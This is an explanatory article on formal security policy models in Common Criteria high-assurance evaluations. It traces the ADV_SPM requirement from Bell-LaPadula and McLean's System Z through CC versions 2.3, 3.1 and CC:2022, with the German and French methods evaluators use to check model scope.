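# Formal security policy models in Common Criteria high-assurance evaluations

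## What is a formal security policy model, and where does it sit in a Common Criteria evaluation?

The Common Criteria (CC) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smart cards to operating systems. It appeared in 1999 and replaced two older sets of rules, one American and one European. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to Common Criteria (2022), known as CC:2022. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the same text as ISO/IEC 15408. The first part of a newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026 with revised terminology, adjusted rules for claiming conformance and some corrections. Older certificates refer to versions 2.3 and 3.1.

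A product's developer writes most of the evidence and usually pays for the evaluation. An accredited laboratory examines the evidence. It follows a companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM), whose numbered checks are called work units. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. In Germany this is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI); US documents call the certification body's reviewers validators. *ITSEC* (1991), the CC's European predecessor, from France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, gives the reason for this kind of arrangement. Buyers could take a manufacturer's word or test the product themselves, but many would prefer an impartial assessment by an independent body.

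An evaluation starts from the security target, in which the developer names the product, the threats it faces and the security requirements it claims to meet. The requirements come from a catalogue, and many have blanks to fill. *Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, gives the example of a product whose audit log is full. The developer can choose whether the product then ignores new events, prevents them or overwrites the oldest records. These policies are quite different, and overwriting records might help an intruder, but a product can earn a certificate with any of them. The developer makes such choices unless a protection profile settles them in advance. A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, and a government or user group often writes it.

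The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), one of seven packages of evidence requirements, determines how closely the laboratory examines the product. A higher level means deeper checking but adds no security functions, though Beckert and colleagues note that people commonly misread the levels as a measure of security. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must supply a formal security policy model (requirement family ADV_SPM), which is a mathematical statement of selected security policies, together with a proof that the product, as modelled, cannot break them.

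The introduction to the 2022 Common Criteria warns that evaluating "irrelevant security properties" can give meaningless results, a warning that applies directly to formal security policy models. A pass is meaningful only for the properties that the laboratory evaluated, and the introduction advises certification authorities and buyers to check for themselves whether those are the properties that matter.

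### Informal, semiformal and formal

The CC took from *ITSEC* the distinction between informal, semiformal and formal specifications. An informal specification is written in ordinary language. A semiformal one uses a restricted notation with stated conventions, such as a data-flow diagram or a subset of English with fixed sentence patterns. A formal one uses a notation based on established mathematical concepts, with exact rules for which statements are well formed, what they mean and which steps of reasoning are valid. *Formal Specifications of Security Policy Models* (Thumser, 2006), a set of slides from the German company T-Systems, lists several kinds of logic that qualify and names software tools for writing and checking proofs, including Isabelle and the B-Method.

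Few people who need to read a security target can follow formal notation, so *ITSEC* required an informal version alongside. Where the informal text was ambiguous, the formal text had to settle the meaning. But a formal policy can be exact and still not be the one the sponsor intended. If the two versions contradicted each other, neither took precedence, and someone had to look outside the security target to find out what the sponsor had meant, then amend one or both.

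### The chain from objectives to code

The policy model is one of several documents in an evaluation. Beckert and colleagues draw them as a chain that begins with the security problem and the security objectives. The chain continues with the security requirements, the functional specification, which describes the product's external interfaces, and the design. It ends with the implementation representation (for software, usually the source code) and the product itself. The policy model is beside the upper half of this chain. It contains the developer's definition of "secure" for the product, and the developer must show that the functional specification corresponds to the model.

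In Thumser's account, a security policy written in ordinary language consists of characteristics, which describe how the product behaves, and rules, which must always hold. The formal model expresses the characteristics as features and the rules as properties, and the proof shows that the features imply the properties. For example, one characteristic is that only the administrator may modify the access rights of an object. The matching feature states in logic that, for every subject x and object y, if a modification by x changes the access rights of y, then x is an administrator. A reader can see that the sentence and the formula agree, but there is no further assurance that they do, because a proof cannot use an English sentence as a premise.

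| Link | What connects the two ends |
|---|---|
| Threats and objectives to security requirements | Written justification; human judgement |
| Security requirements to policy model | Interpretation of the symbols in plain words; human judgement |
| Features to properties, inside the model | Formal proof |
| Policy model to functional specification | Formal proof if both are formal, otherwise a written argument |
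| Functional specification to design | Formal proof for the formal part of the design at EAL7, otherwise a written argument |
| Design to source code | Written argument and tests; no formal proof |
| Source code to running product | Left unclear in the standard, according to Beckert and colleagues |

The links a developer can prove all lie in the middle, between the requirements and the code. At the lower end, Beckert and colleagues complain that nobody ever has to prove that the code conforms to the specification, and they report that software engineers have mocked the whole process as testing the paperwork. Better tools can extend a proof down to the code, and some research projects have done so. The upper end is harder to repair, because a proof that starts from the wrong requirement reproduces the mistake at every level below it.

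### Seven power engines

Thumser works through an example small enough to check by hand. An emergency power supply has seven engines in a row, P1 to P7. Six switches, S1 to S6, sit between neighbouring engines. Pressing a switch flips the two engines next to it, so a running engine stops and a stopped one starts. All seven engines are running at the start. The rule is that they must never all be off at once.

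Five axioms turn this description into mathematics:

1. A state assigns to each of the seven engines a 0 (off) or a 1 (on).
2. The state s0 has every engine off, and the state s1 has every engine on.
3. A set of states is secure exactly when s0 is not in it.
4. Pressing switch i changes the values of engines i and i+1 and leaves the others alone.
5. The set A0 contains only s1. Each set An+1 consists of An and every state that one more press can produce from it. The set A is the union of them all, that is, everything the supply can ever reach.

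These axioms are the features. The property to prove is that A is secure.

The proof uses the parity of the number of running engines. If both engines beside a switch are running, a press stops both and the number falls by two. If both are stopped, a press starts both and it rises by two. If only one is running, they swap and the number stays the same. The number starts at seven, so it is odd after any sequence of presses. Thumser proves this formally by induction. The only state in A0 has an odd number of running engines, and if every state in An does, so does every state in An+1. In s0 all engines are off, so the number is zero, which is even, and s0 is therefore not in A.

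The axioms must also be proved consistent, because anything follows from contradictory axioms, including the security of the product. Thumser points out that the five axioms only define new terms inside a standard theory of finite sets, one equivalent to ordinary arithmetic. Definitions of that kind cannot create a contradiction, so the model is consistent if arithmetic is. The slides leave open how to show formally that a model corresponds to the functional specification.

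The following variation is not in Thumser's slides. Suppose that the building needs at least three running engines. Someone presses S1, S3 and S5 in turn, which stops engines 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. Only engine 7 is still running, so the building has too little power. Yet every step of the proof remains valid, because the axioms are consistent, the count is odd and the supply has not reached the all-off state. Of the 64 states that the supply can reach, seven have a single engine running.

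The mistake is in axiom 3, where the developer defined "secure". Checking the proof would not reveal it. A reviewer would have to know how much power the building draws, and the model does not include that figure.

### Who chose the policy: the Orange Book and ITSEC

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the US military's worry about computer security to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, in which many users worked on one machine. In an early answer to that worry, *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the MITRE Corporation, Bell and LaPadula (1973) gave a general mathematical model of a computer system with exact definitions of security and compromise. Ten years later the Department of Defense wrote its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into classes D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, from lowest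 to highest. From B1 upwards, the vendor had to supply an informal or formal model of the security policy.

Developers were already writing the models in the 1980s. *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (Williams, 1992), a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, states that vendors supply both policies and models and that the Center does not. The Orange Book limited vendors' freedom by requiring, at a minimum, that a system compare a person's clearance with the classification of the information and respect that person's need to know. These requirements were based on laws and military regulations on secret documents. An evaluator who doubted a vendor's model could at least compare it with a policy that the vendor had not written.

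From level E4 upwards, *ITSEC* required a product to implement a formal model of security policy. The sponsor could refer to a published model or supply a new one. *ITSEC*'s examples of published models included Bell and LaPadula's for national secrecy, Clark and Wilson's for commercial transactions, and Brewer and Nash's for firms that must keep one client's information from another. The sponsor also had to explain in plain language how the security target implemented the policy, and show that none of the target's functions conflicted with that policy. The model did not have to cover every security function under *ITSEC*, but under CC:2022 it must cover the product's entire security functionality, according to *Formal methods* (2025), a document from the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA).

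### System Z

The best-known model gives reason to be cautious about assuming that published models are safer than new ones, even though many experts have had time to examine them.

Bell and LaPadula described a computer as a sequence of states. Each state records which subjects (users and programs) currently have access to which objects (files), what a permission table allows, and the security level of every subject and object. A state is secure if it meets three conditions. Under the simple security property, nobody reads a file classified above their clearance. Under the *-property (pronounced "star property"), no program can read at one level while it writes at a lower one, unless it belongs to a small group of trusted programs. Under the discretionary security property, the permission table allows every current access. According to the model's Basic Security Theorem, a system is always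 secure if it starts in a secure state and every step from a secure state leads to another secure state. The theorem has the same structure as the proof about the engines.

John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory thought people were reading too much into the theorem. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), he reversed the *-property, so that programs could copy secret information into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the result. The theorem holds for almost any definition of a secure state, because it is a fact about induction. McLean separated two questions that the theorem had blurred: whether a definition captures what people mean by security, and whether a real system meets that definition.

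System Z followed in June 1986, in an electronic newsletter on computer security, and then in print in *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987). It has only one operation. When anyone requests any kind of access to any file, the system downgrades every subject and every file to the lowest security level, enters the permission in the table and grants the access. The new state meets all three conditions. With everything at the lowest level, everyone has clearance for every file and nobody can write to a lower level, and the table lists the access. System Z is therefore secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, even though it gives anyone access to any secret they request. The definition applies to each state separately, so it does not rule out the downgrading, which happens in the transition between states.

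Some readers dismissed System Z as stupid or bizarre. Donald Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, answered that the problem was "not the system, it is the acceptance criteria". Others argued that the model implicitly included a principle of tranquility, which forbids changes to the security level of an object in use. McLean replied that the 1976 report on the model does not mention tranquility and that one of the report's rules violates it. Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, pointed out that the principle was in the first volume, from 1973. Both were right about the volumes they cited, but specialists still disagreed about what was in the field's standard definition more than ten years after its publication.

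Bell's main reply was that the definition covered three aspects of security and was never meant to capture everything people mean by the word. Anyone who objected to mass downgrading could add a condition against it, but a customer might want it. In Bell's example, a modeller finds this rule in a design and asks the designer whether she meant it. She may be horrified and remove it, or she may explain that the machine is for forward observers, who carry it on their backs and must destroy all sensitive information before they are captured. The machine overwrites every file and then marks the blank files as unclassified.

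The story is a fair defence of the model as a tool for analysis, but Bell also concedes that the overwriting is invisible in the model, which records who has access to files and not what the files contain. This matters to an evaluator because the observer's emergency wipe and the leak of every secret on the machine are then the same transition in the model, and only the designer's answer distinguishes them. The model was also used for more than analysis. McLean quotes the Orange Book's assurance that the *-property is enough to stop hidden malicious programs from compromising information, and System Z shows that this assurance is false.

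Bell called the step that should catch such errors "faithful representation", meaning an accurate description of the system in the terms of the model. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objected that the defenders of access-control models had never defined "faithful" formally. Rushby favoured noninterference instead, a kind of policy under which no action in one part of a system may influence what another part can later observe. This rules out what System Z does, but someone still has to decide which parts may influence which. In Rushby's example, an encryption device, everything that enters as plain text must leave through either the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers, which the network has to be able to read. A bypass that let whole messages through would satisfy this policy, and Rushby says in a footnote that what the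 bypass must do is a separate problem.

McLean came to doubt that security has a single definition, and suggested working out what it means for each application, where people's intuitions are more reliable. Good suggested writing down theorems that should follow if the definitions are right, then trying to prove them. For the power supply, an attempt to prove that three engines are always running would fail at the third press of a switch. Good warned that this check is not foolproof, and it depends on the reviewer knowing to ask about three engines.

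## What must a developer deliver at EAL6 and EAL7?

The wording of ADV_SPM, the requirement for a formal security policy model, has changed twice since version 2.3 of the Common Criteria came out in August 2005. The three wordings differ most in how much of a product's policy the developer must model and in who decides that.

Version 2.3 required a formal model from EAL5 upwards, in a component called ADV_SPM.3. BSI's *Guide for the Transition from CC v2.3 to CC v3.1 for ADV* (2008) shows that version 3.1 dropped this requirement at EAL5 but kept it at EAL6 and EAL7. The component in version 3.1 is labelled ADV_SPM.1, a label that version 2.3 had used for a lesser requirement at EAL4. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022), which now defines the levels, also requires the model at EAL6 and EAL7. A developer may add the model at a lower level but cannot claim EAL6 without it.

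| Version | Levels with a mandatory formal model | What the developer must model | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | EAL5, EAL6, EAL7 | Every policy for which a model is possible | The model is consistent and complete with respect to those policies |
| 3.1 | EAL6, EAL7 | The policies that the developer names | The product cannot reach an insecure state |
| CC:2022 | EAL6, EAL7 | Every security requirement in the security target | The model satisfies properties that cover every security objective |

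### Version 2.3: all policies, within reason

Under version 2.3, the developer had to model all the product's policies "that can be modeled". The phrase left room for argument, because what a developer can model depends on the methods of the day. If the state of the art allowed it, the model had to include at least the access control policies, which govern who may use what, and the flow control policies, which govern where information may go. DCSSI's *Target of Evaluation's Security Policies Formal Modelling* (2008), a note from the French certification body of the time, counts this requirement among the subjective criteria. A developer could claim that a policy was beyond current methods, but a laboratory that disagreed could cite a sentence in the standard.

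### Version 3.1: a blank for the developer to fill in

In version 3.1, the element ADV_SPM.1.1D has a blank in which the developer names the policies to model. (Elements ending in D concern what the developer supplies, and elements ending in C concern what it must contain.) The five content elements all depend on that entry:

- The model must be formal and must identify the policies it covers.
- For those policies, it must define security for the product and prove that the product cannot reach an insecure state.
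- The link between the model and the functional specification must have the right degree of formality.
- The link must show that the functional specification is consistent and complete with respect to the model.
- The link must also show that the interfaces are consistent and complete with respect to the policies named in the blank.

"Complete" here means that the model covers every policy on a list that the developer wrote. Suppose that a smart card's security target has rules about access to memory and about who may load new code. The developer lists only the memory policy, defines a secure state as one in which no program can read another program's memory, and proves that the card never leaves such states. The card then satisfies every element. If it also accepts code from anyone, the model and the proof would not reveal this. The laboratory still examines code loading through the design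 documents, the tests and the vulnerability analysis, but without the formal evidence that distinguishes EAL6 from the levels below.

No criterion in version 3.1 allows a laboratory to object to the developer's choice of policies, so the developer chooses part of what the laboratory evaluates. DCSSI noticed this problem within two years of the new version, and France told its laboratories to keep reviewing the choice as they had under version 2.3. Elsewhere, a developer who wanted to save money had a reason to name the policies that were easiest to prove, which may not be the ones an attacker would try to break.

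The developer states in the security target which policies the model covers, so a buyer can check them there. The buyer can't tell this from "EAL6" on the certificate alone, because the level is the same whether the developer modelled one policy or ten.

Version 3.1 also describes the proof in terms of states, so a definition of security that System Z meets would still satisfy the element.

### CC:2022: the whole security target

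CC:2022 has no blank. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) quotes nine new content elements, 1C to 9C. In shortened form, they are:

1. The model, the properties and the proofs use a well-founded mathematical theory.
2. An explanatory text covers all of them, gives reasons for the modelling choices and includes instructions for repeating the proofs.
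3. The model covers every security requirement that defines the product's security functionality.
4. The properties cover every security objective for the product.
5. The proof shows that the model satisfies all the properties, and that the underlying theory remains consistent.
6. A correspondence rationale shows that the properties proved for the model also hold for the functional specification.
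7. For any semiformal functional specification, a semiformal demonstration shows the same.
8. For any formal functional specification, a formal proof shows the same.
9. The developer identifies every tool exactly, documents it and explains why it is suitable and trustworthy.

Under elements 3C and 4C, the developer cannot choose the scope. The laboratory must give a fail verdict if the model omits any requirement or the properties omit any objective. The rule covers requirements on authentication, privacy and non-repudiation (which prevents people from later denying what they did), as well as access control and flow control.

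These two elements also restore the distinction between features and properties, which version 3.1 had blurred. DCSSI had kept the distinction under version 3.1, treating features as the formal counterpart of some of the security requirements and properties as the formal counterpart of some of the security objectives. CC:2022 uses the same pairing, but for all the requirements and objectives.

Under version 3.1, the developer defined in the model what security meant for the product. Now that definition has to match the objectives in the security target, which is in ordinary language and has more readers. But the developer usually writes the security target too. If the developer leaves a threat out of it, no objective need address that threat, and a model can cover every objective without addressing it either.

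Element 9C exists because a proof is only as reliable as the software that checked it. The developer must give the exact version of each tool, since some versions have known errors that let them accept false proofs. If the developer draws the model as a diagram in one program and proves its properties in another, the translation between the two must also be sound, or the proof may be about a slightly different model.

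The descriptions of EAL6 and EAL7 in Part 5 of the standard do not quite match elements 3C and 4C. They still mention a formal model of "select" security policies, which fits version 3.1 better. The requirement itself is in Part 3, and ISO/IEC published a new edition of that part in May 2026. The 2024 draft of that edition calls the component "Formal TSF model", where TSF means the security functionality.

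### A temporary exception for chips and Java Cards

In Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), European certification bodies acknowledge that comprehensive models have been difficult in practice for complex products, because of the effort needed to write, prove and evaluate them. They therefore allow partial models for a limited time.

The exception applies to security chips and to Java Card platforms, which are smart cards that can run several small applications. These products account for almost all certificates at EAL6 or EAL7 in the last twenty years, so the exception covers most of the products the new rule would have applied to. For a chip, the developer must model at least the memory management and the loading of code, if the chip has those functions. For a Java Card platform, the developer must model at least the firewall that protects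 each application's code and data from the others. The developer must also prove the properties that correspond to the security objectives for these parts.

The security target must state the requirements the developer modelled and the objectives the developer proved. The certificate gives one assurance level for the whole product and another, including the model, for the named parts. Owners of other protection profiles can apply for the same treatment, but they must propose a minimum scope, and the certification bodies decide whether it is meaningful. In December 2025, ENISA published a version of the exception that had been adopted into the EU's certification scheme.

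The exception gives up the complete coverage that CC:2022 introduced, but a chip developer must model at least the minimum that the certification bodies require. In the smart card example above, the developer could no longer leave out code loading.

CC:2022 also provides a permanent way to model only part of a product. A protection profile can divide the product into parts with different assurance requirements. The developer then has to model only the parts to which ADV_SPM applies, but must model those completely. No suitable profiles existed yet in May 2024, so the certification bodies wanted a stopgap.

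### The evidence France asks for

A developer cannot meet these elements with a model and a proof alone. DCSSI lists the evidence that France expected under versions 2.3 and 3.1. The developer may organise the documents freely, but they have to include:

- the source code of the model, which contains the features and properties in formal notation and fixes exactly what the proofs are about;
- the proofs, either as output from a proof tool or worked out by hand, so that the laboratory can check them;
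- an explanation of the model and its concepts, without which an outsider could hardly judge it (comments in the source code help, but do not replace it);
- a justification of the confidence placed in the method and the tools, since a flaw in either could make a false statement provable;
- an argument that links the model to the security target, by matching features to the product's described behaviour and properties to its security objectives;
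- a justification of every hypothesis, meaning every statement that the proofs use but do not prove, and an argument that the hypotheses do not contradict one another;
- the correspondence between the model and the functional specification, which shows that the model describes this product's interfaces.

Under version 3.1, the argument about the security target must also include what the developer wrote in the blank. If the laboratory lacks the tools, the developer must make them available, for example by lending a licence or giving access on site.

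The justification of hypotheses is easy to underestimate because it must include assumptions that the developer never wrote down but that follow from how the model is built. In Thumser's model of a power supply, for example, an engine changes state only when someone presses a switch next to it, but a real engine can also run out of fuel. If engine 7 does so while the other six are running, the number of running engines is even, and pressing S1, S3 and S5 turns them all off. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a power supply whose engines never fail.

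The developer could make someone else responsible for keeping the tanks full. DCSSI accepts such hypotheses if they correspond to security objectives for the product's environment, which the security target lists separately. Buyers can then see that the product's security depends on the fuel and decide whether to rely on that condition.

The argument about the security target bears most directly on whether the developer modelled the right policy, and no machine can check it. The next section explains how laboratories judge it.

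Even if all this evidence is satisfactory, it covers only part of the security target. DCSSI describes the result as a formal proof for "a part of the security target deemed pertinent", and claims only that it increases confidence that the product meets some of its security objectives. The diagram at the end of the note labels the steps from described behaviour to features and from rules to properties as partial modelling. Modelling can therefore leave a policy out of the formal evidence before any proof begins.

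### What EAL7 adds

The security policy model requirement is the same at EAL6 and EAL7. EAL6 requires a complete semiformal functional specification (ADV_FSP.5) and a complete semiformal design (ADV_TDS.5). EAL7 also requires a formal functional specification (ADV_FSP.6) and a formal presentation of the high-level design (ADV_TDS.6). These component numbers are the same in version 3.1.

At EAL6, a semiformal demonstration is enough to link the model to the functional specification. The Common Criteria methodology describes such a demonstration as structured and substantially rigorous, but less rigorous than a mathematical proof. At EAL7, the developer must prove the link for the formal parts of the functional specification, while a semiformal demonstration still suffices for the rest. EAL7 therefore requires stronger evidence that the product's interfaces and design follow the policy, but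 the same evidence that the policy is the right one.

At EAL6 the laboratory confirms a selection of the developer's test results, and at EAL7 it confirms all of them. EAL7 also requires the developer's own tests to cover the implementation. The vulnerability analysis is the same at both levels because both require resistance to attackers with high attack potential. According to Part 5, EAL7 is currently practical only for products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis.

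## How do evaluators check that a model captures the right policy?

For a long time, how evaluators checked a formal model depended on the country. The Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM) had detailed work units for most of the evidence at lower levels, but Thumser pointed out that version 3.1 offered no general guidance for the formal model and referred evaluators to their scheme, the national certification system. Each laboratory therefore had to ask its own certification body. Nine years later, *Addendum to CEM* (Bergé, Furgel and colleagues, 2015) still described the methodology as incomplete for EAL6 and above, the levels at which the model is mandatory.

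By then Germany and France each had a method. In the United States, the evaluators of INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system kernel, had improvised one.

### Germany: an omission needs an argument

BSI issues numbered notes, called AIS, on how to apply the Common Criteria in Germany, and two of them concern formal models. AIS 34 is a methodology for the evidence required from EAL5 upwards. AIS 39 is a guideline for developing and evaluating formal security policy models under both *ITSEC* and the CC. Thumser reported in 2006 that the guideline had proved useful in past evaluations, but both notes were written for CC version 2.1 and needed adapting to version 3.1. BSI has since revised them. In its current list, *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*, both notes are in their third version and the guideline is in version 2.0.

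DCSSI's 2008 note reproduces the thirteen AIS 34 work units on the formal model, two of which deal with scope. The evaluator first checks that the model includes every policy the security target mentions explicitly, and then that it includes every policy the security requirements represent, whether or not the developer calls it a policy. Suppose a smart card's security target has no section on code loading, but one of its requirements allows only the manufacturer to load code. The evaluator would miss that rule in the first check but should find it in the second.

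According to Thumser, a developer has to justify leaving any security requirement out of the model. This is hard to do for two kinds of policy. A developer can always model an information flow policy if the security target contains one, and needs strong arguments to leave out access control. Thumser bases this rule on the state of the art and on version 2.1 of the CC. Version 3.1 had no criterion supporting it, so it remained only as a matter of practice.

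Thumser does not define what counts as a strong argument. The laboratory therefore has to judge the effort of modeling as well as security, because a developer who says a policy is too complicated to model may be right.

The slides also contain a table for finding omissions, with one row for each security requirement. Each row has space for the informal characteristic and rule, and for the feature and property that express them formally. In the illustration, the access control row has all four entries, and several other rows are empty. An evaluator can quickly see where the developer has supplied nothing, but someone still has to read the formulas, since a full row shows only that they exist.

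### France: the evaluator's ideal list

DCSSI's note, which Bergé and colleagues call Note 12, takes over the German work units and extends them to version 3.1. Its main addition is a list that the evaluator writes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. If the sponsor of the evaluation wants one, there is a preparatory meeting. The laboratory and the developer supply in advance a list of the security objectives that need a formal proof. They leave the features for later, because the choice of features depends on the properties.
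2. The evaluator draws up an ideal list of the properties that the model should contain.
3. The evaluator compares the ideal list with the properties that the developer actually modelled. The evaluator does the same for the characteristics, which have to be linked to the properties.
4. The developer justifies the difference.
5. The certification body decides whether the model is good enough.

DCSSI concedes that the wording of the work unit does not seem to require an ideal list. But without one, the check establishes little under version 3.1. Read literally, the work unit requires the evaluator to compare the developer's model with the developer's own list of policies, and a competent developer will make sure that the two agree.

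The laboratory and the certification body apply different standards. The laboratory judges the model only by the state of the art, from the point of view DCSSI calls "the best of formal worlds", and does not consider cost. The certification body may then relax the laboratory's verdict and conclude that the model reaches a minimum acceptable level. It may consider models it accepted in the past and practice in other countries. It may also weigh what the developer would gain from more modelling against the cost of developing the product, but only if the developer commits to doing better in future evaluations.

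This seems a sensible division of labour. The developer usually pays the laboratory, so the laboratory is a poor judge of how much modelling is worth the developer's money. Under the French procedure, the laboratory can say what would be ideal without justifying the cost, and a public authority is responsible for any compromise. DCSSI also wants to hear about disagreements as early as possible. It asks the laboratory to report on the model quickly because the report is likely to lead to several changes.

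An earlier model can serve as precedent to excuse a gap between the ideal list and the developer's model, but under version 3.1 the certification body also fails a model that falls short of the standard set by completed evaluations. That standard should rise over time if developers keep their promises, and stay low if the first models were weak and nobody asked for more. An outsider would struggle to tell which had happened, because the note does not require anyone to publish the ideal list, the developer's justification or the reasons for a concession.

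### What leads to a failure in France

Note 12 names three findings that lead to a fail verdict:

- A requirement that the developer left out of the model is inconsistent with the behaviour in the model.
- The developer left out a requirement that the model should have included.
- Under version 3.1, the model does not match the state of the art of earlier evaluations.

A model can conflict with a policy it omits, even when the developer had good reasons for the omission. Suppose a model of a smart card assumes that a block of memory always belongs to the same program, while an unmodelled requirement allows an administrator to reassign memory. The proof would then be about a card that differs from the one in the security target. To find such conflicts, the evaluator has to compare the model with all the policies in the target, including those the developer did not model.

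The second finding depends on what the model should have included, which in turn depends on the ideal list and how the certification body interpreted it. Failing a model for an omission therefore relies on an earlier judgement about what it should include.

DCSSI expects disputes about the level of detail as well. A sentence in the security target can be much broader than its formal counterparts. For example, "The card controls access to memory" might correspond to one formula or to fifty. The formal version must be detailed enough for a reader to identify the mechanisms the developer will actually implement, and to show that they meet the security need. DCSSI says the certification body may have to decide whether the detail is sufficient, too.

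The evaluator also compares the model with the functional specification, which describes the card's real interface, to find restrictions that appear only in the model. For example, if the model lets programs request only valid memory addresses, the specification must contain the same limit. Otherwise the proof may not cover the invalid requests that an attacker would send to the card.

The evaluator writes the ideal list, but it may not be fully independent of the developer, because the discussion in France starts from the security objectives in the security target, which the developer usually wrote. In Thumser's power supply, the developer defined "secure" to mean that the seven engines are never all off, which is a mistake if the building needs three engines. If the security target has the objective of keeping the building supplied, the evaluator has a good chance of asking how many engines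 that takes. If the target's only objective is that the engines are never all off, the ideal list will probably contain the same mistake as the model. Knowledge of the state of the art would help only if somebody had modelled a similar power supply before.

### A proposal to put everything on the list

*Addendum to CEM*, from the EU-funded research project EURO-MILS, describes a method for separation kernels, which are small operating system cores that divide a computer into partitions and control what passes between them. The method is based on AIS 34 and Note 12 but changes the ideal list. The evaluator takes what Bergé and colleagues call "a very restrictive position", in which every security policy is on the list by default and the developer has to justify leaving any of them out of the model.

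Under this rule, two laboratories evaluating the same product would start from the same list. The evaluator would no longer need to work out what an expert would want to prove, which removes some subjectivity but also some of the expertise that the French procedure relied on. The developer would still have to make the argument, as in Thumser's account. The proposal has no arbitration step and does not mention cost.

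An early work unit in the proposal has the evaluator ensure that the model formalises "at least one security policy". This is weaker than the rule that all policies belong on the list. Elsewhere the proposal is stricter than its predecessors. If the functional specification is semiformal, the developer gives each requirement an identifier, which makes it possible to calculate the share of requirements the model covers, and justifies each omission. The project's partners only suggested these demands, and no laboratory had to follow them.

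### Fourteen work units for everyone

In November 2022, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) added fourteen work units for the formal model to the international methodology, so they no longer vary by country. The evaluator uses them to check the model against the security target, and may accept the two only if they match in scope.

The evaluator maps the elements of the security requirements to the elements of the model, and the elements of the security objectives to the properties. Any omission means a fail verdict, so the developer can't justify one with a good argument, as in Germany and France. The work units also have no provision for weighing cost.

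But a developer can also make the model match the security target by putting fewer requirements in the target, which then takes less work to model completely. Evaluators cannot prevent this through the work units on the model, because there they check the model against the target as written. They examine the target itself in other work units, and a protection profile can set minimum requirements for it.

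After confirming that nothing is missing, the evaluator performs two more work units to check whether the entries are accurate. For the requirements, the evaluator checks that the model reflects each definition and that the explanatory text addresses the intent of the requirement as well as its concepts. For the objectives, the evaluator compares the formal properties with the informal sentences they are supposed to express. This second comparison is the methodology's most direct check on whether the developer proved the right thing, but the guidance on it is two sentences long and has no example.

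In the power supply example, if the security target's objective is to keep the building supplied, the property "never all off" does not represent it accurately, and the evaluator should fail it. If the objective is only that the engines must never all be off, the property represents it perfectly, and the evaluator would find no mismatch even though the property does not ensure that the building stays supplied.

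### Is the abstraction appropriate?

Every model leaves things out, and the evaluator has to decide whether the omissions matter. Thumser's model of a power supply, for example, has no fuel, temperature or clock. Without such omissions, few people could prove anything about a real product.

Under CEM:2022, a model may be more or less abstract than the requirements as long as this does not affect the properties. In an example from Common Criteria, the requirements call for access control down to single individuals, while the model describes the control of groups of users. This model is inaccurate if there are properties related to authentication. For example, suppose a hospital allows only the doctor treating a patient to open that patient's file. With a model of groups, the developer can prove that only doctors open files, but cannot state the hospital's rule because the model has no symbol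 for an individual doctor.

The criterion measures the abstraction against the properties, so whoever chooses the properties also decides which omissions count. Bell and LaPadula's model, for example, does not record what files contain, which is a problem only if a property refers to their contents. If the properties are too weak, a crude model looks adequate.

In a later work unit, evaluators examine how the model corresponds to the functional specification. They must determine whether the level of abstraction is appropriate, this time for the properties as well as the model. The Common Criteria describe this determination as an essential part of the evaluation, but the work unit contains no test for it. Evaluators have to decide whether the developer's tables, diagrams and explanatory text are sufficient.

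The decision is hardest when the functional specification is only at the level that EAL4 requires (ADV_FSP.4). The evaluator then has no formal proof to help check the link between the model and the interfaces, and must rely mostly on their own judgement. This case can arise even though a formal model is mandatory only from EAL6, because Europe's temporary exception for security chips and Java Cards allows a developer to combine EAL4-type evidence for the whole product with a formal model of some parts.

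### Rerunning the proofs

The evaluator must reproduce the developer's proofs by following the developer's instructions and must get identical results. The evaluator checks paper proofs by hand.

Rerunning a proof shows that it exists, is complete enough to run and belongs to this version of the model. It is weaker evidence that the proof tool is correct, because the evaluator uses the same tool as the developer and a fault in it could produce the same wrong answer twice. A second tool from another source would be a better test, but the work unit does not require one.

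Evaluators must also understand what the proofs assume. They examine every unproven assertion and determine that none leads to a contradiction. But a consistent assertion can still be false, as "no engine ever fails" would be for a real power supply.

Bergé and colleagues note that a complete formal proof of a model's consistency is usually impossible because of the nature of formal systems. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In practice, the developer proves what is specific to the model and relies on general arguments for the underlying theory. Thumser said more bluntly that a developer can obtain consistency "by literature reference".

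Two more work units cover the link to the functional specification. The evaluator examines any semiformal demonstration and reruns any formal proof. In October 2025, *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)*, from CCMB, the board that maintains the standard, changed one word in an element of the functional specification requirement for EAL7. The element now calls for a semiformal description of the interfaces instead of a formal one, so the semiformal demonstration matters at the highest level too.

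### Can the evaluator trust the tools?

In the first work unit, the evaluator identifies the mathematical theory behind the model and the proofs, and searches the scientific literature for known pitfalls that could lead to a paradox. In three work units near the end, the evaluator returns to the mathematics and asks about the software.

In one work unit, which is mostly routine, the evaluator checks that the tool versions have no known soundness problems and that they reproduce the developer's results. In another, the evaluator examines how well a tool implements its theory, because the software's treatment of a symbol can differ slightly from the symbol's mathematical definition.

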